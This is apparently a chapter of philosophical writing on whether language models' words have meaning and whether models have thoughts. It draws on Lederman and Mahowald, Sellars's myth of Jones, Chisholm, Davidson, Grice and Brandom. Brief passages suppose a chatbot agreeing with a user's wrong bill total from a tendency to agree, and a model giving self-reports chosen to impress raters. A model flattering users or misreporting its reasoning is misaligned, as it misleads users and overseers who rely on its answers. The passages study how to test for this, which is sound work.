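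### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the copies still refer to him, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how far a language model could be like that. They use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They base it on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that these models are a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. On this view, if a model's text means anything, it must get its meaning from text that people wrote, as the photocopies do, and this can happen without any supervision.

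But models also print sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how such a sentence could be meaningful by starting with much simpler machines:

- One machine picks single words at random from a collection of texts and copies them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, as a photocopy would. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are meaningful but the sentence isn't, because nothing except luck put them together.
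- Another machine takes a whole sentence and replaces the names in it with other names from its texts. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought of it before, but it is meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it started with.

A new sentence therefore has to inherit both the meanings of its words and whatever binds them together. Grammar isn't enough to bind them, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest intelligibility, which a string of words has if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models that learn from intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and if they learned from gibberish they would produce gibberish. So they seem to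 be sensitive to the right feature of their data, though false sentences can be intelligible too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use their imaginary community, which writes as English speakers do but means different things, to argue that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility either. But a photocopier would also print the same marks whichever community had written the page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Each community can also understand its own texts, so the example changes what the texts mean but not whether they are intelligible. It therefore doesn't test Lederman and Mahowald's claim.

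### A name for part of a drawing

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism, then present a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had called him that.

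In the second, stronger case, a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald didn't report testing this, but they thought the models of the time could easily do it, as they could already draw pictures in code and change named parts of them. Suppose a model draws a house out of slashes and underscores, then prints "I'll call the chimney Velk" and "Velk leans to the left." If the chimney in the drawing leans to the right, most readers would call the second sentence false, so that sentence seems to be about the chimney.

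"Leans" and "left" can inherit their meanings from the training text, but "Velk" can't inherit its reference, because nobody could have used the name for that chimney before the model drew it. If the letters do occur somewhere in the training data, perhaps as a surname, they refer to something else there. Sensitivity to intelligibility can't explain how a new word gets its meaning, because it only explains how words that already have meanings combine.

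A bibliotechnist could try to find the missing intention in some other person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

1. The people who gave feedback during training may have supplied it. But models without that training also produce apparently meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that such models could do the naming task well enough.
2. The developers may have intended the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first team's model could name a chimney.
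3. The user may have intended the new name to refer to whatever the model described. But a program that generated random prompts might happen to produce the same request, and the answer would seem no less meaningful.
4. The reader may supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. But suppose that a species of frog croaked only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, and it still wouldn't be a word.

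The second and third replies rely on judgements that a bibliotechnist might not share. Someone who thinks the user's intention matters can say that the answer to a random prompt only looks meaningful. A bibliotechnist might also suggest that the sentence "I'll call the chimney Velk" inherits its meaning in the ordinary way, and that this is enough to introduce the name. But a sentence can be meaningful without anyone using it to name something, just as a printed script for launching a ship is meaningful but doesn't name any ship.

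If a model has intentions, Kripke's theory can explain how the new names it introduces refer. On that theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing, and the model could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take novel reference to be some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On the undemanding view they have in mind, a system has these states if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and they don't conclude that models are conscious. They also have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who accepts that most of a model's text is meaningful and denies only that the new names refer. Anyone who already doubts that models have intentions can easily take this position, so their argument is unlikely to persuade a determined sceptic.

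### How much an existing language provides

Grindrod thinks philosophers have wrongly applied theories of how mental states get their content to a model's words, instead of theories of how words and utterances get theirs. He doubts that a model's internal states meet the usual conditions for mental content, because he thinks pretraining gives the model a task about words, not the world. But someone who uses a word relies on an existing language, which may provide much of what the user lacks.

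The philosopher Gareth Evans was dissatisfied with Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo took it to be the name of the island, and although he presumably meant to use it as others did, it now refers to the island. Evans later proposed that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers know the thing directly, can recognise it, and add to the information, while consumers only pick the information up. Everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today is a consumer, and they all still refer to him.

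Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They can answer questions about a name, rephrase their answers and expand on them, which suggests that they have stored the kind of information that belongs to a naming practice. Even models without special training for the task did fairly well at sorting names into people, places and organisations. Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because different people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which practice a word belongs to.

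Grindrod's second example is Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions. People keep reproducing a word partly because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, even when a particular hearer forms no belief. A word's function depends on its history, not on what is in the speaker's mind. When an ant traces a word in the sand, the word's function has nothing to do with how the marks got there. Grindrod thinks the function does help explain why a language model prints a word, because the model learned when people use the word and so became sensitive to what they use it for.

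Both theories make it plausible that a model's "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. They help less with "Velk", which only the model has used and which has no history of being useful to anyone. Grindrod says that models are only consumers, but in the drawing case there is no producer for the model to rely on. If "Velk" does refer, the model seems to have started a naming practice itself. Grindrod also admits that words such as "that" are hard to account for without intentions, because other explanations often depend on pointing or tone of voice. He suggests that intentions may be one way for words to get their meaning, and that models' words get it another way.

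### From meaningful words to mental content

If the history of "Peano" is enough to make a model's word refer to him, then the word's reference is hardly evidence that the model has any thoughts about him. A photocopy of Luke's article refers to Peano too. Unlike a photocopier, a model has to do a great deal of processing to produce a sensible new sentence, and some of that processing may involve states with content. The evidence for such states is what the model can do, and that evidence would be just as good if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that the output is meaningless, since the model would print the same text either way. Nor would meaningless output show that the model has no mental content, because an animal can have thoughts without words.

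A new name is a better test, since the model can't have learned from its data what the name refers to. A user could ask for the same drawing with Velk upright and everything else unchanged. If the model straightened the chimney, and handled similar requests correctly with other drawings and invented names, that would be good evidence that it keeps track of which name goes with which part. This is close to the link Hattiangadi and Schoubye require between a concept and a word. Such success still wouldn't show that the model intended to tell anyone about the chimney, or that it believed the chimney leaned.

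## What follows for machines if thoughts are posits modelled on speech?

When a model straightens the chimney called Velk on request, it is natural to guess that something inside it keeps track of the chimney. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that people could have arrived at the idea of a thought by a guess of this kind. In his story, which philosophers call the myth of Jones, a man named Jones posits thoughts to explain what people do, much as physicists posited molecules to explain how gases behave. Jones describes these thoughts in terms that people already used for speech. If our concept of thought works like that, it might apply to a machine on the same sort of evidence.

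### Jones and his theory

Sellars starts by imagining prehistoric people who speak what he calls a Rylean language. He named it after the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained much of our talk about minds as talk about how people behave and would behave. These people can describe only public objects and their public properties. They have words for "not", "all" and "if", and can say what would have happened if things had been different, but they have no words for thoughts or feelings. Tripodi explains in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* that they do think, but lack the concept of a thought.

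Next, Sellars lets the people in his story talk about what words mean. They can say that "rot" means red in German, or that something a neighbour said is false. Someone who says that "Es regnet" means it is raining implies that German speakers say it in roughly the circumstances in which English speakers say "It is raining", and with roughly the same results. The remark wouldn't work unless this were so. But Sellars doesn't think this is part of what the remark means, and he doesn't regard talk about meaning as shorthand for talk about causes and effects. The people also learn to make rough theories that explain what they can observe in terms of things they can't.

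Then Jones notices that nobody has explained how people behave intelligently in silence. When people talk their way through a task, others can follow why they do each thing. But a woman might also come to a river, find the bridge gone, stand there for a minute, and walk back to the village for a rope without saying a word. Jones theorizes that something like talking went on inside her, and that when people do speak, their speech is the last stage of the same kind of process. He calls the inner episodes thoughts. Even when a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones holds that the inner episode, not the spoken sentence, made him eat.

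Like other theories built on a model, this one comes with what Sellars calls a commentary, which limits the comparison. Like utterances, thoughts can mean that there is a rope in the village, or be about the rope. But the woman has no hidden tongue in her head, and her thoughts make no sound. Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, a defence of Sellars, argues that we needn't extend the comparison to grammar either. People can often express one thought equally well in sentences with different structures, so it would be arbitrary to assign one of those structures to the thought itself.

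So far, Jones and his friends know about their own thoughts only as they know about other people's. Tom watches Dick and concludes that Dick thinks it will rain. Dick can use the same evidence to conclude "I think it will rain." Jones then trains Dick to say such things without observing his own behaviour, by applauding when Dick's behaviour supports the report and frowning when it doesn't. Dick's reports become fairly reliable, and people begin to say that each of them has privileged access to their own thoughts.

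Sellars was arguing against the view, common since Descartes, that people know their own mental states first and best, and get the concept of a mental state only by having such states or by being born with it. According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, he doesn't need the story to be true, because a coherent story in which people get the concept in some other way is enough to show that we don't have to accept the traditional view. Rosenthal thinks Sellars also believed that early humans gradually developed the concept in something like this way. The story also inspired research in developmental psychology that treats children as learning a sort of theory of other people's minds.

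### Fires and molecules

The story about Jones is a myth, but Sellars thought that the inner episodes were real. He says that thoughts are "in" people as molecular impacts are in a gas, and not as ghosts are in machines. Molecules really do rush about in still air, though nobody can see them. By contrast, to call a piece of wood inflammable is only to say what it would do near a flame, and unlit wood has no hidden fire inside it. If "she thinks there's a rope in the village" were like "inflammable", it would only summarise what the woman does and would do.

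Sellars rejects the summary view partly because it seems circular. It explains thinking as a tendency to behave intelligently, but when we say what makes behaviour intelligent, at least when it isn't just habit, we end up mentioning thinking again. In *Sellars on thoughts and beliefs*, Parsell reads the myth as showing how a person's reasons can cause what they do while still being open to criticism from other people.

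Jones doesn't define thoughts by nerve cells either. Sellars imagines chemists who work out a successful theory before anyone has noticed electricity or magnetism, and later identify some of the things they posited with electromagnetic ones. Similarly, thoughts might turn out to be events in the brain. Sellars mentions that many people already identified them with events in the cortex "functioning along the lines of a calculating machine", although Jones has no such idea. Jones's theory doesn't restrict thinking to living cells, but it doesn't follow that calculating machines think.

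Jones models thoughts on speech and doesn't introduce them as experiences. He needs a second theory, with a different model, for sensations. To explain why someone can seem to see a red triangle when there isn't one, he posits states that resemble, in certain respects, a red and triangular copy inside the person. So if the myth is right about our concept of thought, that concept doesn't require a thought to feel like anything. Phenomenal intentionality theorists, who trace aboutness to experience, could still be right that thoughts depend on experience, but they would have to argue for it.

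Sellars thought it would be misleading to call our present concept of thought theoretical, since people now report their thoughts without inferring them from evidence. But something can start as a posit and later be known directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes his view as allowing direct knowledge of our own thoughts "although thoughts and sensations are theoretical posits". Rosenthal compares thoughts to genes, which biologists first posited as whatever carries genetic information and could later examine under a microscope.

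### Chisholm's letters

Chisholm thought Sellars was wrong about how speech relates to thought. In letters they published in 1958, he wrote that thoughts "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", but that nothing would be intentional if thoughts weren't. Chisholm (1984) defended the same view in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, arguing that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses.

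Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that Sellars and Chisholm both rejected attempts to reduce talk about the mind to talk about behaviour, and that both thought we also need to talk about language. Sellars even accepted that meaningful speech expresses inner thoughts, which cause it. Marras (1973) explains in *On Sellars’ Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity* that Sellars’ claim about speech was "in the order of conceiving" and not "in the order of being". There is therefore no circularity in saying that thoughts cause speech and that we get our concept of a thought from speech. Similarly, we might know an extinct reptile only from its footprints. The reptile made the footprints, but everything we can say about it comes from them.

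Chisholm also objected that if the people in the story thought a little about their own remarks about meaning, they would see that these remarks entail statements about the speakers' thoughts. In his view, when they say that a man's words mean it is raining, they are already saying something about his mind. Rosenthal replies that this seems obvious to us only because we grew up with Jones's theory. He may be right, but Chisholm could answer that we find it obvious because it is true.

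Whether Chisholm is right depends on whether the people in the story can talk about meaning without referring to thoughts. Suppose a parrot says "It's raining." They need some way to say that the parrot doesn't mean anything by it, or at least doesn't mean what a neighbour would. If they could only say that the neighbour has a thought and the parrot doesn't, Chisholm would be right. Sellars answers that the neighbour's words, unlike the parrot's, have a place in a whole pattern of speech and action. Whether this answer works depends on his theory of meaning. Others have objected to the set-up itself. Marras thought it incoherent, and Timm Triplett found it too implausible to take seriously. Triplett and deVries debate its plausibility in a dialogue, *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*

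In 1984 Chisholm proposed to settle the matter by seeing which order gives the simpler set of concepts. His own attempt does without inner speech and starts from the undefined notions of attributing, considering and endeavouring. On this theory, to believe something is to attribute a property to oneself. If I believe that the person across the street is married, I attribute to myself the property of living opposite exactly one person, who is married. Chisholm wasn't discussing machines, but his theory would imply a demanding condition for them. A chatbot could have a belief about France only if it could attribute to itself some relation to France.

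John Searle sided with Chisholm in *Intentionality* (1983). He allowed that comparing thought with language can help explain thought, but only as a teaching aid. He said we have to explain what it is for words to mean something by what it is for a thought to be about something. Rosenthal objects that Searle confuses what a thought is with how we come to understand what it is. He also asks where the concept of a thought would come from, if not from speech. Being conscious of thinking that it's raining won't supply the concept, because a person must already have it to be aware of the state *as* a thought that it's raining.

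Rosenthal is right that thought could come before speech even if our concept of thought is modelled on speech. But the distinction between thought and our concept of it also helps Searle, who could accept the whole myth as an account of the concept and still say that only brains, or things with the same causal powers, have thoughts. Similarly, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth fitted everything people once knew about water, but it wasn't water. So the myth doesn't show that a machine could think, though it does give a reason to count a machine's behaviour and internal workings as evidence of whether it thinks.

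### Davidson and the need for another speaker

Donald Davidson thought that neither speech nor thought could be explained by the other. He argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) roughly as follows:

1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be false.
2. It can get the idea of a difference between what someone believes and what is true only by interpreting what others say.
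3. So only a creature that can interpret speech has beliefs.

The first premise seems to rule out the people in the myth, who have thoughts without the concept of a thought. But they can call a neighbour's statement false, and Davidson could say that anyone who can do this already has the concept of belief, even without a word for it. On that point he would be close to Chisholm. The premise is hard to accept anyway, because it means that babies and dogs have no beliefs. If we did accept it, we would have to ask whether a chatbot can treat a user as mistaken. Chatbots often tell users they are wrong, but whether this involves any grasp of the difference between belief and truth is as hard to establish as whether they have beliefs.

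Gauker (2026) thinks that neither Davidson nor Sellars explains how people communicate. He says Davidson wrongly assumed that languages aren't essentially shared. He objects that, in Sellars's account, Jones models thoughts only on speech that people direct at themselves, such as "No bridge, I'll need a rope," which the woman at the river might have muttered.

### Are Grice and Sellars answering the same question?

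Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions towards an audience. This need not put him on Chisholm's side, because he and Sellars may have been answering different questions. Grice asked what makes it the case that someone means something, while Sellars asked how people could have come to have the concept of a thought. Intentions might give utterances their meaning even if people first formed the concept of an intention by modelling it on speech.

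This reconciles them only in part, because the people in the myth have to understand talk of meaning before they have any concept of an intention. If "She means that the bridge is gone" were simply a statement about her intentions, they couldn't understand it. So one can combine Sellars's view with Grice's theory if that theory is an account of what goes on in speakers, but not if it is an analysis of what people *say* when they say what someone means. Sellars also warns against thinking of all speech as an instrument for expressing thoughts. When the woman mutters at the river, she isn't trying to affect anyone.

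Rosenthal thinks Sellars and Grice directly conflict, and he uses lies to argue that Sellars is right. He takes what a speaker means to be the content of the thought that the words express. A liar who says that it's raining has no such thought, so according to Rosenthal he means nothing by his words and is only pretending to. Grice has to say that the liar means the same as an honest speaker, since both intend the hearer to believe that it's raining. Rosenthal counts this against Grice, but most people would agree with Grice. We blame the liar because he told us it was raining and meant us to believe it. A Gricean can still distinguish the two speakers, since only the honest one believes what he says.

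If Rosenthal is right, a chatbot playing a character who is bad at geography means nothing by "The capital of France is Lyon", and the same is true of a person playing the part. More generally, on Grice's theory we would look for signs that a machine was trying to affect the user, while on Sellars's we would look for an inner episode that leads to its words. A machine that only talked itself through problems, with no idea that anyone was listening, could meet Sellars's condition without meeting Grice's.

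### Jones studies a language model

Rosenthal holds that the content of a thought depends on its connections with other thoughts, with perception and with behaviour. In his only remark about language models, he suggests that this may help to explain some of their shortcomings, since he considers their connections "highly limited and local". He gives no evidence for this description, and it suits a system that only continues text better than one that takes in images and uses tools. From here on, the application to language models is the writer's own, though it draws on points that Sellars, Rosenthal and Gauker made about people.

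Jones began with intelligent behaviour that nobody's speech explained. A model that prints only an answer can produce similar behaviour. Suppose a user asks what currency people use in the country whose capital is Lima, and the model prints "The sol." Neither the question nor the answer mentions Peru. Jones might posit an inner state with the content that the country is Peru, and say that this state led to the answer.

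Jones would have to compare his posit with simpler explanations. One is that the model tends to print "The sol" after questions like this, which is true but only restates what he wanted to explain. Another is that the model has memorised a link between these words and this answer. If the question appeared often in its training text, that may well be correct, and Jones should drop his posit. But the memorised link would explain only this answer. He would need another for the country's largest lake, and more for its neighbours and official languages. A complete list of the network's calculations would account for all these answers, but it wouldn't show what they have in common.

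Jones's posit would be most useful in explaining mistakes. Suppose the model said instead that the currency was the boliviano, that the country had no coast, and that its flag was red, yellow and green. All three answers are wrong about Peru but right about Bolivia. If the model had memorised each answer separately, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all three errors to fit the same country. The pattern would make sense if, at some earlier stage, the model had taken the country to be Bolivia.

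The posit also has consequences for what happens inside the model. If one state carries the information that the country is Peru, then replacing it with the state for Bolivia should change the currency, the coast and the flag together. Jones couldn't try this on his neighbours, but researchers can try it on a network. If they found no such state, his theory would be wrong, however well it had predicted the answers, just as chemists were wrong to explain burning by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Someone who says that a system has beliefs whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well enough runs much less of this risk, or none.

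If the experiment worked, Jones would have found a state with content, but it might not be a belief. Rosenthal points out that Jones's theory allows for different kinds of thought, since people also say things like "Let it be that the rain stops", and the states behind these utterances are desires. The state for Bolivia might also be active when the model writes a story about a traveller who thinks Lima is in Bolivia.

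### Where the comparison with human speakers breaks down

Jones would have to write a new commentary for a language model, because some things he could take for granted about his neighbours aren't true of it. A neighbour who said that the bridge was gone had usually seen that it was. A model may print that Lima is the capital of Peru because thousands of people who believed it wrote it down. The thoughts behind the words would then be the writers'. But his neighbours also learned a lot from other people, so this doesn't by itself show that a model has no thoughts of its own. The writers' thoughts also can't explain what a model says about something no writer had in mind, such as the chimney called Velk.

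Learning from so many writers causes another problem. Each person in the myth speaks for themselves, but a model has learned to continue texts by people who disagree with one another. So when it prints "The bridge is gone", the state behind the words might have the content that the bridge is gone, or only that the speaker in this text would say so. To investigate, Jones could have the model write a scene in which a traveller who hasn't heard about the flood should head for the bridge, while the narrator should still know that it isn't there. To write the scene well, the model would have to distinguish whether the bridge is there from what the traveller would say about it. Jones could then test which of the two affected its answer when a user asked for directions.

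Jones could also assume that his neighbours mostly said what they thought, especially when they were thinking out loud. Gauker's complaint that Sellars considered only self-directed speech is relevant to chatbots, because nearly everything a chatbot prints is addressed to a user, and its developers have trained it on which answers people prefer. Suppose a user adds up a bill wrongly and the chatbot agrees with the total. Jones would normally posit the thought that the total is right. But the chatbot might have a state that carries the correct total, along with a tendency to agree with people. Jones could check by giving it the same bill without the user's total.

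Many models now write out a series of steps before they answer, and developers often call this text "thinking". By Jones's standards it is speech, even if the software hides it from the user, because he posited thoughts as the *causes* of speech. The steps do differ from the hungry man's remark about food, because the network takes them in again as it writes the rest, so they can affect the answer as a person's notes can. But the network may have been going to give the same answer before it wrote the first step, in which case the steps justify the answer without helping to produce it. Researchers can test this by changing a figure in one step of a calculation and letting the model continue. If the final total changes to match, the written steps are helping to produce it. If the total stays the same, the steps may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the wrong figure.

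The comparison is weakest for a model's reports about itself. Dick learned to report his thoughts because Jones applauded his reports only when Dick's behaviour showed that he had those thoughts. A language model learns to print "I think" from people who were reporting *their* thoughts. In later training it is rewarded for answers that people rate highly, but the raters usually can't tell which internal state led to an answer, so they can't reward only accurate reports as Jones did. A chatbot that says it added two numbers by carrying the one may only be repeating how people describe addition.

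Rosenthal also finds a gap in Sellars's account of Dick. Practice in judging his thoughts from his behaviour should make Dick better at doing so, but it doesn't explain why he would stop needing to observe his behaviour. Sellars asks in passing whether it had to turn out this way ("need it have?") but doesn't answer. Rosenthal's own explanation starts from the fact that "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" are true in different circumstances but appropriate to say in nearly the same ones. Once people are used to both sentences, anyone ready to say the first is ready to say the second, without observing themselves. The second sentence expresses a thought about the thought expressed by the first. Rosenthal calls this a higher-order thought, and he thinks that having one makes the first thought conscious.

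A language model could learn to swap these sentences from text alone. It would then print "I think it's raining" whenever it would print "It's raining", and its reports would always agree with its assertions, but that agreement wouldn't show that either sentence expressed a thought. Researchers could learn more by asking for something the model couldn't produce by rewording its answer, such as which of two clues in a detective story had led it to name the butler. They could remove one clue at a time to see which had made the difference, and then reward the model only for reports that matched, as Jones did with Dick. They would have to test it afterwards on other kinds of question, because it might instead have learned to pick the clue most likely to impress a human reader.

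## Is using words in the right inferences enough for meaning?

Sellars needed an account of meaning that doesn't rely on thoughts, because the people in his story about Jones talk about what words mean before anyone has proposed that thoughts exist. In *Meaning as functional classification* (1974), he argued that to say what a word means is to say what function it has in a language. If that is right, a language model would mean red by "red" if it used the word just as English speakers do, which involves more than writing sentences.

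### The jobs that "red" does

Sellars reads "'Rot' in German means red" as classifying the word "rot", although the sentence appears to relate the word to a colour. On his reading, someone who says it is telling English speakers that "rot" plays the same role in German as "red" does in English. Similarly, someone who calls a bottle top a pawn is saying how players may move it, not what it is made of.

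The job of a word like "red" involves three kinds of move:

- Language-entry moves go from the world into language. Someone looks at a ripe tomato in good light and says "That's red."
- Moves within language go from some sentences to others. "The tomato is red" implies that it is coloured and rules out its being green all over.
- Language-exit moves go from language into action. Someone says "I'll take the red one" and takes it.

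A parrot could learn to say "red" whenever it saw a red card, which resembles an entry move, but it couldn't conclude that the card was coloured. In a passage quoted in *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023), Sellars says that words describe things, rather than merely label them, only because they place those things "in a space of implications". By that standard, the parrot's "red" is at most a label.

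A text-only model is in the opposite position. It can make a huge number of moves within language, but it never sees a tomato. If a user types "The tomato is red", the model is responding to a sentence, so its reply is still a move within language. Some language models can make the other two kinds of move. A model with image input can print "red" because a photograph shows something red, and a model that controls a robot can end a chain of reasoning by picking up the red block. Tools can also provide exits, for example if the model's output turns a lamp red. *Language-Entry and Language-Exit*, in the online You On AI Field Guide, is therefore now too general when it says that language models structurally lack these moves.

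These links count only if the model's answers depend on them. A model that calls every banana yellow, whatever its colour in the photograph, receives an image but still bases its answers on sentences about bananas.

Sellars doesn't require beginners to intend to follow the rules, so lacking that intention wouldn't by itself stop a machine from making these moves. In a passage quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he describes "pattern-governed" behaviour, which shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave that way, not because anyone intends to produce the pattern. A child's parents correct her for calling a lime red long before she can state a rule about colour words. Training a network reinforces behaviour in a similar way, but the parents correct the child because they know what "red" means. Pretraining reinforces false sentences as readily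 as true ones, whereas later training on people's preferences is more like the parents' corrections.

### Meaning as a causal role

Theories on which meaning depends on inferences come in two families. One, conceptual-role semantics, says that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a thinker's reasoning. That role consists of the inferences the thinker tends to make, whether or not anyone holds the thinker to them. Ned Block used the example of f = ma. Students learn the terms "force" and "mass" together, by learning how they relate, and most couldn't say much about what mass ultimately is.

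Piantadosi and Hill (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, a reply to Bender and Koller, who thought that a system with no access to coconuts couldn't learn what "coconut" means. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. Even for ordinary objects, they argue, knowing what a word refers to isn't what matters most. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, but we recognise such things as stamps because we know that a stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

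Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn the relations between concepts from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text, much as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, meaning how colours are arranged by similarity. Patel and Pavlick (2021) found that, after a few examples linking words to the world, models could align the arrangement they had learned with the real one.

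On this view, a text-only model's "red" already has part of its meaning, and image input would add to it. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture some aspects of human meaning. They say which aspects can't be determined from a model's architecture or training data, because that depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), cited in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, noted that the field was split. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

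### How much a causal role leaves open

If every inference a person makes with a word contributes to its meaning, then learning anything new about raspberries changes what she means by "raspberry". No two people would mean quite the same thing by a word, and the meanings of a language model's words might change at every step of training. Philosophers call this problem holism. One reply is that only some inferences matter, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried", but Quine argued that there is no principled way to separate these from ordinary beliefs about bachelors.

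Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore (1991) added a problem about combining words. Suppose people who learn that something is a brown cow infer that it is dangerous. If that inference were part of the meaning of "brown cow", it would have to come from "brown" or "cow", and neither supplies it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) reply in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that a language model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, without anyone telling it which is true by definition. Their reply describes how models learn, but it doesn't explain how a person or a model could understand the phrase "brown cow" the first time they encounter it.

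A better reply to holism is that sameness of meaning comes in degrees. Piantadosi and Hill say that "water" already meant something before anyone knew its chemistry and that its meaning then became richer. We can roughly measure such similarity. Lample and colleagues (2017) matched words in different languages by aligning their vectors, without giving the software any translations. That doesn't explain how phrases get their meanings, but it makes it less worrying that no two speakers have exactly the same concept of a raspberry.

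It is harder to explain truth in terms of a word's role in inference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the two rules that logic students learn for "and": from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. A logic gate can have the same structure without meaning anything. They say that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins express propositions, and they deny that those sentences do. This objection depends on their earlier argument that a model's sentences are meaningless. A defender of conceptual roles can also answer that "and" is connected with thousands of other words, while the gate has only one simple pattern.

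More connections may not be enough to determine what words refer to. On Putnam's Twin Earth, "water" has the same role in people's thinking as on Earth but refers to a different liquid. So Piantadosi and Hill go too far when they say that the right relations between concepts let you determine reference. Block thought a theory of meaning needed a second part to deal with reference and truth. The colour experiments fit that view, since models learned from text how colours are arranged but still needed some examples to connect the arrangement to the world. Sellars, by contrast, includes entry and exit moves in the role itself.

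It is also unclear whether language models make inferences at all. "Salt" often appears near "pepper", but salt on the table doesn't imply that there is pepper. "Red" and "green" appear in similar sentences, although a thing that is red all over can't be green. Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has learned part of what "stamp" means once it assigns a high probability to people sticking stamps on letters. But it might do so because it has memorised the phrase. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), whom Arai and Tsugawa cite, tested systems meant to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The systems often relied on shared words, so they might accept "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor."

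Those systems are old, but the distinction they failed to capture still matters. In an inference, the conclusion depends on the content of the premise. We could tell a model that stamps in some country are made of thin glass, then ask what would happen if a letter landed on a stone floor. If it answered many unfamiliar questions of this kind correctly, and changed its answers when we changed the premises, that would be good evidence of inference, even though the network produces its answers statistically.

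### Being bound by what you say

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, following Sellars, says that a word's role consists of the inferences that speakers *ought* to make. These can differ from the inferences they tend to make. A gambler who sees a roulette ball land on red five times, for example, may conclude that black is due. If the meaning of his words consisted in the inferences he tends to make, this one would be part of it, and it would be hard to say why it was a mistake. In the slides for *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) says that sentences get their content from the implication relations in which they serve as premises and conclusions.

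His central terms are commitment and entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which includes the responsibility to justify the claim. An entitlement is the right to make the claim. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives his examples. Someone who says a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. Someone who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to say that a storm is likely, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising. Speakers justify and challenge claims within what Sellars called the space of reasons.

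Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to. Suppose Ann and Ben are picking berries. Ann holds one up and says "It's red."

1. Ben treats her as committed to its being red, and therefore to its being coloured.
2. If she also says it is green all over, he counts the two claims as incompatible, so she can't be entitled to both.
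3. Ann thinks it is a raspberry and concludes that it is ripe. Ben knows that it is a blackberry, and blackberries are unripe when they are red. By his score, what she said commits her to its being unripe, although she would deny this.
4. She has good eyesight and is standing in daylight, so he takes her to be entitled to her claim. He can repeat it, and if someone asks how he knows, he can refer them to her.
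5. If he then notices that she is wearing tinted glasses, he can challenge her. She has to give another reason or withdraw the claim, along with anything she based on it.

The example of the two kinds of berry comes from Brandom, as retold by Muhammad in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. Ann also keeps score on Ben, and neither's score is official. According to Brandom, understanding "It's red" is knowing how to make and assess moves like these. His theory is meant to explain meaning without starting from anyone's inner representations. One might object that Ben must already have thoughts about Ann to keep score on her. Brandom answers that Ben can treat her as committed in practice, for example by no longer relying on her word, without first having the concept of a commitment.

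A user can keep score on a chatbot in the same way. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a chatbot's output can lead people to keep score even though the chatbot itself may not, because scorekeeping requires speakers who hold one another accountable.

### Do language models have standing?

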